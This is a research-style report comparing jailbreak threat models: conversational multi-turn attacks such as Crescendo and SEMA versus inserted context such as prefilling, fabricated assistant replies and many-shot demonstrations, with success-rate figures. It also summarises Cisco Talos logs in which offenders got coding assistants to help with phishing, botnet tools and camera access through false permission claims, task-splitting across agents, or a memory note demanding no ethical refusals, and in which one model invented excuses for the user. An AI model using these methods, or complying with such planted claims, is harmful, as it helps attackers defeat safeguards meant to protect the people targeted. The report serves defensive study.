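# What jailbreak attackers need to know and control: ordinary multi-turn conversation compared with inserted context

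## What an attacker can know, write and try

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with fraud or weapons. Attackers look for wording or circumstances in which this training fails. A single-turn attack consists of one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads over several messages and replies.

Published attacks differ considerably in what the attacker must be able to do. Crescendo, a multi-turn method, uses only conversation, moving in small steps from a harmless opening towards the forbidden request. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's input with hundreds of invented dialogues. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, so that the model continues from them. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, covers all three in two sentences.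 That is reasonable in a list of threats but less helpful for choosing a defence, because an attacker who can converse with a model cannot always write the model's turns as well.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and adds to the end of it, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The sequence normally opens with the system prompt, which holds instructions from the operator, the business that runs the application. The user's messages and the assistant's replies follow in order.

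A chat template turns all this into one sequence by adding markers that show which text came from the system, the user and the assistant. The markers and the text between them are the model's only evidence of who wrote what. Templates differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker's label in front of every turn. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn, and if a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

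The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a chat model's input contains significantly more tokens than the chat window displays. The context also grows with each turn, because the model keeps no memory between requests and has to be sent the whole conversation again. At the tenth turn, the model receives nine old messages, nine old replies and the new message.

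In a chat window, the service does this resending out of the user's sight. Programmers who call the model directly often do it themselves. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and shows how to "manually construct a past conversation". Companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. This saves the programmer some work, but the earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI still bills it as input at every turn.

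Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, write the process as a formula:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t-1})

Here t is the turn number, q_t is the message the attacker sends at that turn, M is the model under attack, and r_t is its reply. The vertical bar means "given". The history H_{t-1} contains every earlier message paired with its reply, from (q_1, r_1) to (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), and is empty at the first turn.

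The formula applies whether or not the replies in H_{t-1} are real. In a genuine history, the model wrote them, so each reply is the output of the same formula at an earlier turn. The attacker chooses the questions but can't change the replies. In a fabricated history, the attacker writes the replies too and presents the result as a real conversation. Suppose someone wants a model to answer questions about gardening in rhyme. With a genuine history, they have to get the model to produce the first rhyme. With a fabricated one, they write two rhymed replies, attribute them to the assistant, and ask a third question.

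The system prompt is also part of the context, though the formula has no symbol for it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested its effect by holding each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They used five ordinary texts that gave the model a personality, such as an extraverted or a conscientious one. Against Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, one attack's success rate rose from 2% of requests to 58%. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. All seven models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The study still shows that the success rate of one attack on one model can vary widely with text that the attacker may neither see nor control.

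### Knowledge, control and tries

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. In this report, the goal is always to get content that the language model would ordinarily refuse to give. Access means what the attacker can write, and resources means how many tries the attacker has.

An attacker benefits most from knowing the system prompt, the chat template and the safeguards, which include classifiers, separate models that screen inputs, outputs or whole conversations. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang and colleagues) gives its attacker no view of the system prompt or the classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows an older convention of computer security and assumes an adversary who knows how the defended system works. Real attackers fall somewhere between the two, and they learn some of what they know through ordinary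 use. For example, according to Anthropic's guide to the Claude programming interface, *Using the Messages API*, a refusal comes with a field that identifies the category of policy behind it. Honest developers need that information to handle refusals properly, but attackers can read it too.

What an attacker can control is separate from what the attacker knows. Every attacker can write user messages. Some can also write the assistant's past replies, and some can write the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates control from knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It counts the ability to submit queries as a capability, and familiarity with a model's architecture or training data as knowledge. The taxonomy covers far more than chat models, and its list of capabilities omits the one that most needs to be listed for jailbreaks, which is writing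 the other party's half of a conversation.

An attacker also has a query budget, which limits the number of messages, retries and restarts. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), which presents an automated attack, defines the attacker's objective as success within B queries to the model. *MT-JailBench* sets separate limits on turns, retries, interactions with the target and the number of strategies the attacker may sample. After each reply, the attacking program advances, retries, restarts or stops.

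An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence or to the model's replies. Backtracking means removing a refused message from the conversation and trying another in its place. It gives the attacker both another try and some control over the history, because repeatedly deleting the exchanges that went badly lets the attacker choose which of the model's genuine replies remain.

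Attackers vary enormously in how many queries they can make and how much computing power they have. GCG, a 2023 attack that requires the model's weights, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a suffix of only 20 tokens, by the count of Nasr and colleagues. No one would type that total of 256,000 queries into a chat window by hand. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker large computing resources because they want to learn whether a defence can fail at all. For an operator deciding when to suspend an account, it may be more useful to know how much effort the failure takes.

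A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an attack succeeded. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, has the judge compare the model's output with the original forbidden request, because the attack may have disguised that request beyond recognition. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target tasks, that the judge counts as successful. If a study sets 159 forbidden tasks and the judge finds that the model carried out 53, the rate is one third.

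### Levels of access

The table sets out what an attacker can read and write at six levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can write |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The model's replies and any notices the service displays | New user messages |
| Chat window with message editing | The same | New user messages, and replacements for the attacker's own earlier ones, which the model then answers afresh |
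| Programming interface with client-supplied history | Replies, plus whatever else the interface reports, such as the reason for a refusal or, on some services, token probabilities | All user messages and all past assistant replies, real or invented |
| Prefilling | The same as through the programming interface | The first words of the reply the model is about to give |
| Control of the system prompt | The operator's instructions and the model's replies | The instructions that precede the conversation |
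| Possession of the weights | Everything, including parameters, probabilities and internal states | Every token of the context, template markers included, and the weights themselves |

A row does not always include the access in the rows above it. A customer who calls a developer's interface directly usually controls both the history and the system prompt. On recent Claude models, that customer can also add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. A member of the public using a shop's assistant may be talking to the same model but have only the chat window. An attacker who has the weights, however, has all the access in the rows above and also avoids any safeguard classifier that runs on the provider's servers.

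Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's past replies. It tells them that earlier turns need not have come from Claude and that they "can use synthetic assistant messages". This is useful when a developer wants to show the model the desired style of answer or carry over a conversation that began with another model.

Prefilling also has legitimate uses. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for "ant", the developer supplies the start of the answer, up to a bracket, and the model adds a single letter. But access to prefilling has been shrinking. The example uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had scheduled to retire on November 30, 2026. Agno, a software maker that had to work around the change, reports in its notice *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support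 prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model at home can still prefill its answers, and for some models Hugging Face documents a way to prefill the hidden reasoning too.

Attackers have lost much less of their control over the conversation history. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the encrypted records of reasoning that newer Claude models return with their replies. If a developer sends such a record back after changing the system prompt, the tools or the messages that preceded it, the request fails. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2, which launched on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since the end of August. The check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, not to prevent jailbreaks.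 An attacker can still invent Claude's visible replies, because a developer can choose to have the affected records dropped, and the edited conversation then goes through.

### What "black-box" leaves open

Most papers on jailbreaks describe their attacker in a single word, usually "black-box". A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see weights, probabilities or internal states. The term describes what the attacker can see, but not whether the inputs may include the assistant's past replies, and papers that use it make quite different assumptions about this.

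The narrowest reading confines the attacker to the chat window. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, the adversary can use only the user input interface and cannot see inside the classifiers. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey jailbreaks of AI agents, add that a black-box adversary cannot modify the system prompt. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) gives its attacker much more control over the conversation history, since the attack works by planting invented dialogue there. The attacker does this through either a chat API or a web page, and in the second case must also know the chat template. The paper calls this setting "strict black-box" because the attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data.

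Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, go further and write the developer message, a slot that OpenAI introduced at the end of 2024 to take over functions of the system prompt. They report that around May 2025, OpenAI's models rejected their attack text almost every time it arrived as a system message, while the identical text did substantially better as a developer message. By September 2025, the system message worked about as well. The attacker knew the same amount about the model whichever slot the text was placed in.

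Xu and colleagues recognise at least part of the difficulty. Their black-box attacker has access to the model's programming interface, but they rule out prefilling so as to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. They do this in a separate clause because the term "black-box" alone doesn't exclude it. Nasr and colleagues improve on the term by distinguishing a black-box attacker who sees token probabilities from one who sees only the generated text. But both attackers may send "arbitrary inputs", and the paper doesn't define whether an assistant's turn counts as an input.

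Papers disagree about which attacks count as "black-box". In PAIR, a well-known attack, one language model writes prompts and revises them based on the target's answers. Park and colleagues class it as black-box. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues class it as grey-box because it learns from the target's responses, and they reserve "black-box" for ready-made prompts that don't use this feedback. By their definition, an attacker who holds an ordinary conversation and adapts to the replies is grey-box, while one who rewrites the developer message is black-box. The second attacker has more privilege, although "grey-box" usually implies more access than "black-box".

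### Inserted text without special access

Inserting context does not always take privileged access, so dividing attackers into those who insert malicious context and those who only talk would not fix the terminology either. Anyone can write a long invented dialogue between a user and an assistant and paste it into a single ordinary chat message, which makes it part of the context. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* observes that users can enter any string in their own part of the conversation, limited only by the model's vocabulary.

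When an attacker pastes a scripted dialogue into a chat message, the template wraps the whole script in the markers of a user's turn, so the assistant's lines are formally a quotation within that turn. The same script sent through a programming interface can arrive as a series of separate turns, with the markers of real replies. The attack in *Dialogue Injection Attack* has two threat models, depending on the attacker's access. Through a programming interface, the attacker doesn't need to know the template, because the service adds the markers. Through a web page, the attacker has to know or infer the template in order to imitate the markers. That knowledge can make up for the missing access if the service lets the imitated markers through.

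Text inserted through privileged access does not have to be malicious to help an attack. Park and colleagues placed personality prompts in the system slot, and some of them made a fixed attack far more successful even though they were ordinary text with no bearing on safety. The agents that Mia and colleagues study read web pages, files and the output of other programs, so an attacker who writes one of these can supply part of the context without joining the conversation.

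## The case that ordinary conversation is enough

Crescendo needs no inserted text: the attacker holds a normal conversation, and needs only a programming interface to automate the attack. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe it as completely black-box and say that it makes no assumptions about the target model. All three work at Microsoft. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, though its experiments use models from 2023 and 2024.

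This attacker needs only the chat window, the lowest of the six levels of access in the table above, and may know nothing about the system prompt, the chat template or the safeguards. However, the threat model does not limit the number of queries, and the attack does use retries.

Russinovich and colleagues contrast Crescendo with attacks in which the attacker "explicitly adds context to the query". Their examples include many-shot jailbreaking and a 2023 attack that put invented exchanges into the conversation history. They write that Crescendo uses no adversarial or malicious text in its prompts because it relies on the model's own output.

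If ordinary conversation is enough, defences against inserted text miss the easiest attack. A provider can withdraw prefilling or reject invented replies without hindering an attacker who only sends ordinary messages. A filter on user messages also has little to catch, because the most incriminating text in the conversation comes from the model. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, a shorter account for USENIX's online magazine, name one limitation: the target must keep a history of the conversation. Nearly all chat products do.

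### Why an innocent history helps

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question related to the forbidden task. Each later message refers back to the model's last answer and asks for a little more. Russinovich and colleagues say this works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they produced themselves.

The paper also compares the attack to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which bases an attack on this technique, cites a 1966 study in which people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a far larger and more obtrusive one. Evidence about people can't establish how a language model works.

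The Crescendo paper offers better evidence, from a task in which the aim is to get a model to write a paragraph containing the f-word. Sentence A asks for a short history of English profanity, Sentence B asks for a short history of the f-word, and Sentence C asks the model to write a paragraph "using it". The researchers left out some of the earlier sentences and estimated how likely the model was to comply with Sentence C.

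| Messages sent | Estimated chance of compliance with the last |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, then B | 99.99% |
| B, then C | 17.3% |
| A, then B, then C | 99.9% |
| A, then B, then C reworded to name the f-word | Under 1% |

Sentence A makes the model much more likely to comply, although it asks only for information that a library would supply. Without sentence A, the model would probably refuse even to give the history of the word. The history also does more than give "it" something to refer to. The pronoun refers to the same word whether or not the conversation began with sentence A, yet the chance of compliance is 99.9% with that sentence and 17.3% without it.

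The last row keeps the whole history and changes only the wording of the final request. When the request includes the f-word instead of pointing back to the model's text, the model almost always refuses. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that using the model's output works better for an attacker than stating the task. The result may also show how shallow the model's safety training was. Sentence B contains the same word, yet the model readily complies with it after sentence A, so the word alone does not trigger a refusal. The model refuses when the word appears in a request to use it, and a pronoun was enough to disguise that request.

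A figure of 99.9% in this table means that the model was almost certain to begin its reply with "Sure", not that a judge approved 999 of 1,000 replies. The researchers tested a single model, Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant replies with "Sure", so they used the probability of "Sure" as the first word to estimate success. All the percentages come from one conversation about one swear word. They show that a large effect of this kind existed in a 2023 model, but not how large the effect is in a current one.

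The researchers then fed the model's answer to sentence B back to it one sentence at a time, and the probability of success rose as more of the answer was included. The fourth sentence had the largest influence, but when they removed it, the probability still reached 100%. Removing the next most influential sentences gave similar results. The rise faltered only where the model had included a reminder that the word was controversial. The effect therefore seems to come from the accumulated text rather than a single trigger phrase, so filtering out such phrases may not prevent it.

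For an ordinary conversation to work as a jailbreak, it has to be about the right subject. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, using Llama-2 13B, a smaller model from the same 2023 family. Their attack asks two harmless questions related to the forbidden request, then makes the request after the model has answered them. This succeeded 87.6% of the time. When they replaced the two questions with random ones, the rate fell to 6.7%, or 13.3% if they also reworded the final request.

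The model's answers matter as well as the attacker's questions. When Cheng and colleagues sent both preliminary questions and the request in a single message, so the model couldn't answer in between, the attack worked only 40% of the time. With no preliminary questions, a reworded request succeeded 20% of the time, and adding a single question raised this to 73.3%. The test used only 15 requests with two trials each, but the gaps are too wide for the small sample to explain.

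Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues complicates the claim that the attack succeeds because the target model wrote the earlier answers itself. They put the preliminary questions to Mixtral, a model with weaker safety training, then pasted the questions and Mixtral's answers into one message to Llama-2 along with the final request. This succeeded 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than a real conversation with Llama-2, because Llama-2 sometimes refused a preliminary question and Mixtral did not.

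It seems, then, that the answers help because of their content, whichever model wrote them. This suggests that genuine and inserted histories exploit much the same weakness and differ mostly in what the attacker must be able to write. It doesn't count against Crescendo as a method of attack, since someone who can get the right text by asking for it doesn't need to take it from another model.

### Automating the conversation, and doing it by hand

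Russinovich and colleagues also wrote a program, Crescendomation, in which GPT-4 acts as the attacker. The attacker receives the forbidden task, a description of the method and some examples of successful attacks. It writes an opening message, then reads each of the target's replies and writes the next message, keeping a summary of each earlier reply. A judge, also GPT-4, rates how fully each reply accomplishes the task, and the attacker uses the rating to choose its next message.

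The GPT-4 judge sometimes concluded that a reply had carried out the task but still marked the attack as a failure, on the ground that success would violate its safety rules. The researchers added another GPT-4 judge to catch this kind of reasoning and checked the best results by hand.

If the target refuses, or a content filter intervenes, the program backtracks. It deletes the message from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacking model's record, marked as refused. Each run allows ten rounds and ten backtracks, or at most twenty messages. The researchers ran the program ten times for each task, so a task took at most 200 messages, far fewer than the 256,000 queries of GCG. The program also outscored many-shot jailbreaking in the researchers' own comparison.

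On most tasks, the quickest successful run took fewer than five turns, and on some it took only one. Four of the five target models wrote a post calling climate change a hoax in response to the first message. In those cases the attacker only had to phrase the request suitably, with no gradual escalation. The conversational method was more useful on tasks that models were more likely to refuse. For example, the program needed ten turns to get an explicit sex scene from Claude 3 and failed to get one from GPT-3.5 or Llama-2.

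The researchers did better when they attacked by hand. They tried ten tasks on seven models, several of which they reached through public services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations with at most four attempts at each task. In two of the 69, Gemini Pro produced the text but a filter on the public service blocked it, so an attacker using that service would not have received it. The researchers confirmed those two jailbreaks through the programming interface, which didn't have the filter. They also got past the safety instructions in the chat services' system prompts without needing to read them.

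Most of the manual attempts involved backtracking. ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit a message they had already sent, so when the model refused, the researchers rewrote the question and submitted it again. This removed the refusal and kept the useful part of the conversation. Where a service had no edit button, they opened a new session, which discarded the whole conversation.

*Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) gives some evidence on why removing a refusal helps. Wu, Huang and colleagues placed different conversation histories before the same forbidden request and found that the model was more likely to refuse again if the history contained earlier refusals. They tested only ten requests and measured refusal much as Russinovich and colleagues had, by the probability that the reply would begin with "I".

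Russinovich and colleagues varied the number of backtracks against GPT-4. Some tasks, such as a political post about Joe Biden's mental decline, succeeded every time without backtracking. The hardest tasks became much more difficult without it, and extra rounds of conversation only partly made up for its absence. "Ordinary conversation" is still a fair description, since the edit button used to backtrack is an ordinary feature, but the method does depend on backtracking for hard tasks.

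It also depends on skill, which is not part of the threat model. In another test on 100 tasks, the program failed on nine, and the researchers completed all nine by hand. They invented the attack, so they are not typical chatbot users. Their results show what a capable person could do with a chat window in 2024, but are weaker evidence of what most people would manage.

### Later variants and what they need

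Most later attacks keep the same restriction on access. In their survey of the field, *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker as someone who sends user messages, observes the replies and adapts. Later attacks differ from earlier ones in how much tooling the attacker uses and how closely the attacker follows the replies.

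Weng and colleagues automated the foot-in-the-door technique. A helper model, GPT-4o-mini, writes twelve requests that lead from a harmless question to the forbidden one, and a program sends them to the target in order. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused request. If the target's previous answer was more cautious than the question called for, the program prompts it to bring that answer into line with the question. Otherwise, the helper writes a new request that falls between the last successful one and the refused one. The attack took an average of 16 queries per forbidden task. With three attempts at each task, it reached success rates of 94% and 91% on two benchmarks, averaged over seven models from 2023 and 2024.

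These figures have not held up well elsewhere. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran several attacks on HarmBench, where Weng and colleagues had reported 91% for their foot-in-the-door attack. That attack averaged 23.5% in the rerun, and Crescendo averaged 40.9%. Feng and colleagues counted one attempt instead of three and tested partly different models. They also generated the attackers' messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini and then replayed them to the other targets, which puts a method that adapts to replies at a disadvantage. But the foot-in-the-door attack scored only 18.2% on GPT-4.1-mini itself, where that disadvantage does not apply. Both teams were presenting their own competing attacks, and it would be unwise to treat either number as the success rate of foot-in-the-door attacks in general.

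Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested the idea more cleanly by removing adaptation. They used fixed scripts of five messages, with no retries or rewording. They sent each full script to seven models, and then sent its last message alone. The final request is identical in both conditions, so any difference must come from the history or from chance, and using 1,500 scripts keeps the effect of chance small.

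The results vary widely between models. For 1,000 scripts about illegal activities, the history raised the success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% on GPT-4o mini, from 28.9% to 43.9% on GPT-5, and from 0.1% to 1.7% on Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it from 1.3% to 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For another 500 scripts that sought offensive content, GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini were less compliant when the history was included.

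An innocent history therefore does not weaken every model, and by 2025 some developers had found a way to resist these particular scripts. But the scripts were a weak attack, because they ignored the model's replies and couldn't recover from a refusal. Their low success rate should give little reassurance to a developer worried about attackers who can. While writing the scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo also noticed that mentioning the sensitive topic more often led to more refusals.

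SEMA, the attack that Feng and colleagues introduced, also ignores the replies, but it plans much better. A trained attacking model writes all the user messages before the conversation begins. The target still answers each message in turn, so the history is genuine. An earlier test in Crescendo suggested that this could work. Many conversations that had succeeded against one model succeeded again when the same questions were sent to a different model, even though some questions referred to answers that the new model had never given.

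With SEMA, most of the effort goes into preparation. The attacker needs an open model to train, a practice target, a judge and several hundred forbidden requests. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, as both attacker and practice target. At first, the attacking models tended to refuse to write attacks. Feng and colleagues prefilled the attacking model's answer with "1.", so that it continued with a numbered list, and then trained it on the lists it produced. So even this purely conversational attack involves prefilling, but on the attacker's own model, not the target.

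The attacking model then learned by trial and error. For each plan, the practice target answered all the messages, and the judge scored the final answer on its risk, its detail and how well it matched the original request. Scoring the match guards against what Feng and colleagues call intent drift, in which a conversation moves to a harmless subject. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask innocent questions, which the target never refused, and the attack success rate was zero.

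With one attempt per task, SEMA had an average success rate of 80.1% on one benchmark across two small open models and GPT-4.1-mini. Its rate was lower against GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, at 36.0% by one judge and 57.7% by another. On a different set of tasks, SEMA and Crescendo both scored 15.1% by the stricter judge. An attacker who doesn't read the replies saves effort, but a well-defended target can still stop most single attempts.

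Reading the target's replies may help an attacker. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, trained an attacking model that responds to the target, and scored each of its messages separately so that it could learn which ones had helped. The model succeeded on about 98% of tasks, averaged over four targets and three benchmarks, compared with 87% for SEMA. The two methods differ in both their training and their use of replies, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

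Wu and colleagues make a different criticism of the earlier conversational attacks. They argue that these methods "all inherently require inserting sensitive phrases into the context", which makes the dialogue look suspicious and encourages refusal. They tested this with pairs of three-turn dialogues that were identical except that one version replaced the sensitive words with neutral terms such as "steam train". The sensitive words made refusal more likely.

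This and Crescendo's claim that its prompts contain no malicious text can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Sentence B in the profanity example is an innocent request that contains the term "f-word". "Inserting" here means only that the attacker types the phrase in an ordinary user message, without writing any of the assistant's half of the conversation.

Their own attack keeps sensitive words out of the early turns. The model first writes about a harmless subject in a form that would also suit the forbidden one, such as a list of materials followed by steps. It then rewrites the text for another harmless subject and, in the last turn, for the forbidden one. The sensitive word has to appear in that last turn, which is where it made the profanity example fail. The two results may not conflict, since the models and tasks were different, but they show that advice about wording from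 one attack does not necessarily apply to another.

The analogy method's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. One automated judge found that it succeeded on 96.0% of tasks in a benchmark of 50, averaged over six models, while another scored the same replies at 61.3%.

None of these attacks requires the attacker to write the target's replies or read its system prompt. Their other needs vary considerably.

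| Method | What the attacker needs besides a way to send messages | Use of the target's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo by hand | Skill, and either an edit button or the patience to start again | Reads each reply and refers back to it |
| Crescendomation | A programming interface, an attacking model and judges | The attacking model reads each reply before writing the next message |
| Foot-in-the-door ladder | A programming interface and a helper model | The helper checks for refusals and overcautious answers |
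| Fixed five-message scripts | A template and a list of topics | None |
| SEMA | A trained attacking model, with a practice target and a judge for the training | None during the attack |
| Analogy-based attack | An attacking model and a judge | The attacking model rewords messages that fail |

### What offenders typed

All this evidence comes from researchers, who have time, computing power and an interest in novel methods. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of people it considered malicious or at least suspicious. Talos had collected a large number of the records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on a user's machine, including logs of the prompts. These people had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes, a member of Talos told the news site Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs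 reveal evolving tactics*).

In the logs Talos examined, most of the time a user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers break into practice systems, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Users seldom had to prove these claims. One operator repeatedly described the work as a contest while the assistant was gaining access to live surveillance cameras.

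In another case, a user wanted to send messages to tens of millions of addresses, disguised as account updates from a site called Tubely. The model objected that many of the recipients had never joined the site, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that Tubely once had about 50 million members. The model dropped its objection and called the messages accurate. It also explained away the names of other companies on the address lists, suggesting that they were labels an internal team had chosen, an excuse the user had not offered. As in Crescendo, the model itself wrote some of the text that justified its compliance.

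Conversation sometimes worked against the offender. One user asked for a tool to flood networks with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built it. As the user came back for repairs, it became clear that the tool was controlling nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object and kept objecting even when the user said the devices were virtual machines, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The history grew more incriminating with each turn, the opposite of what a Crescendo attacker wants, though this may not matter to an attacker who gets what they want early.

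Models firmly refused other users. One declined to run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade another model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then gave up on persuading it and switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

The most organised operation in the logs avoided refusals by dividing the work. Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, gave more than a dozen AI agents small tasks described in neutral language, and no agent knew the overall aim. Talos found almost no sign of refusals. Li and colleagues call this pattern session-splitting and point out that a defender has to connect several sessions to notice it. Their experiments cover only attacks within a single conversation, so the logs provide the practical evidence of session-splitting that their survey lacks.

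Some offenders wrote context in advance. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a statement that all targets were "pre-approved" in the AI tool's persistent memory, along with an instruction to proceed without ethical refusals. The tool loaded this text into every new session. This is closer to writing a system prompt than to chatting, but it required no special privilege because the memory belonged to the user. Because of such cases, the logs are a less pure example of ordinary conversation than Talos's summary suggests. Still, the inserted text was the same plain claim of permission that other users typed into the conversation.

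The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful criminals may use more careful methods. Talos does not report how many requests the models refused, so the logs show that simple claims can work, but not how often. For some offenders, including the French-speaking operator of a password-stealing system, Talos recovered instruction files and tools but no conversations.

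The focus on cybercrime limits the conclusion further. A request to probe a server for weaknesses is routine for a security tester and criminal for an intruder, and a claim of permission is often the only visible difference between them. Few other forbidden requests come with such a convenient excuse. The approach that persuaded a coding assistant to scan a website may not work for someone who wants help with a weapon such as a nerve agent, and the logs contain no test of this.

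Some of the successes may not be jailbreaks. Talos describes one user whose files listed the permitted targets, the excluded ones and the payment for each kind of flaw, and it concludes that this was probably a legitimate researcher. The model was right to help. If a dishonest user makes the same request and falsely claims permission, a model that helps may be doing what its developer trained it to do for honest customers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who do this work for a living. More refusal training would not help much here, because the model still could not check who is telling the truth.

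## Attacks that write part of the context themselves

Less than a year after Crescendo appeared, two of its three inventors, Russinovich and Salem, published an attack that needs almost no conversation. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) describes how an attacker who controls the conversation history can make up a history in which the model has already offered to help.

There is a strong argument that this kind of control matters more than skill in conversation. In a genuine conversation, the model can refuse at any turn, and on the hardest tasks Crescendo depended on backtracking after refusals. An attacker who writes the model's replies doesn't have to elicit them. The attack fits into a single request, takes little skill once someone has written it, and can be reused unchanged on other models. If this argument is right, providers should worry about who can write the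 context before they worry about persuasive users.

*Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence for this view. The attack, which inserts one invented reply, succeeded on an average of 94.8% of forbidden requests across eight models from 2024 and 2025. ActorAttack, the strongest multi-turn method in the comparison, averaged 82.8%. Both methods had up to three tries at each request, though each of ActorAttack's tries could last five turns. But many-shot jailbreaking, which inserts far more text, averaged only 6.7%, so being able to write context isn't enough on its own, and success depends heavily on what the attacker writes.

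### Examples of compliance

A language model can learn a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. If the context contains three English sentences with French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will usually translate the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and developers rely on it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used in-context learning to get around safety training. Their attack lists several forbidden requests, each with a compliant answer, and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. The examples can be about other subjects because the model only needs to copy the pattern of complying. The table gives the attack success rates for three models from 2023 on two sets of forbidden requests, AdvBench and HarmBench.

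| Examples | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | Vicuna-7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 12% | 45% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% | 58% | 87% |
| 15 | 79% | 55% | – | 89% |
| 20 | 81% | 65% | – | – |

The gaps occur because the two smaller models ran out of context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but after ten it complied with nearly half of the AdvBench requests, so a tester who stopped at five would have thought it safe.

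Wei and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful part, P_H, and a safe part, P_S:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Safety training makes λ, the weight of the harmful part, very small. Each compliant example then counts as evidence that the harmful part is the one writing, because such an answer is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from P_H as from P_S. The expected harmfulness of the reply comes within ε of that of P_H alone once the number of examples, k, satisfies

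k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Since λ appears only inside a logarithm, if training makes it ten times smaller, the attacker needs only ln(10)/Δ more examples, or about five if Δ is 0.5. The proof assumes that the examples shift the balance between the two parts but don't change how either behaves. Real models are surely more complicated, but the formula suggests how a handful of examples could undo a large amount of training.

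The small context windows of 2023 limited this attack. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., NeurIPS 2024) extended it to hundreds of examples once longer windows became available. Against Claude 2.0 (2023), the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. On requests for malicious uses, the success rate was still rising when the input reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

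Anil and colleagues found that the improvement follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = Cn^(−α) + K

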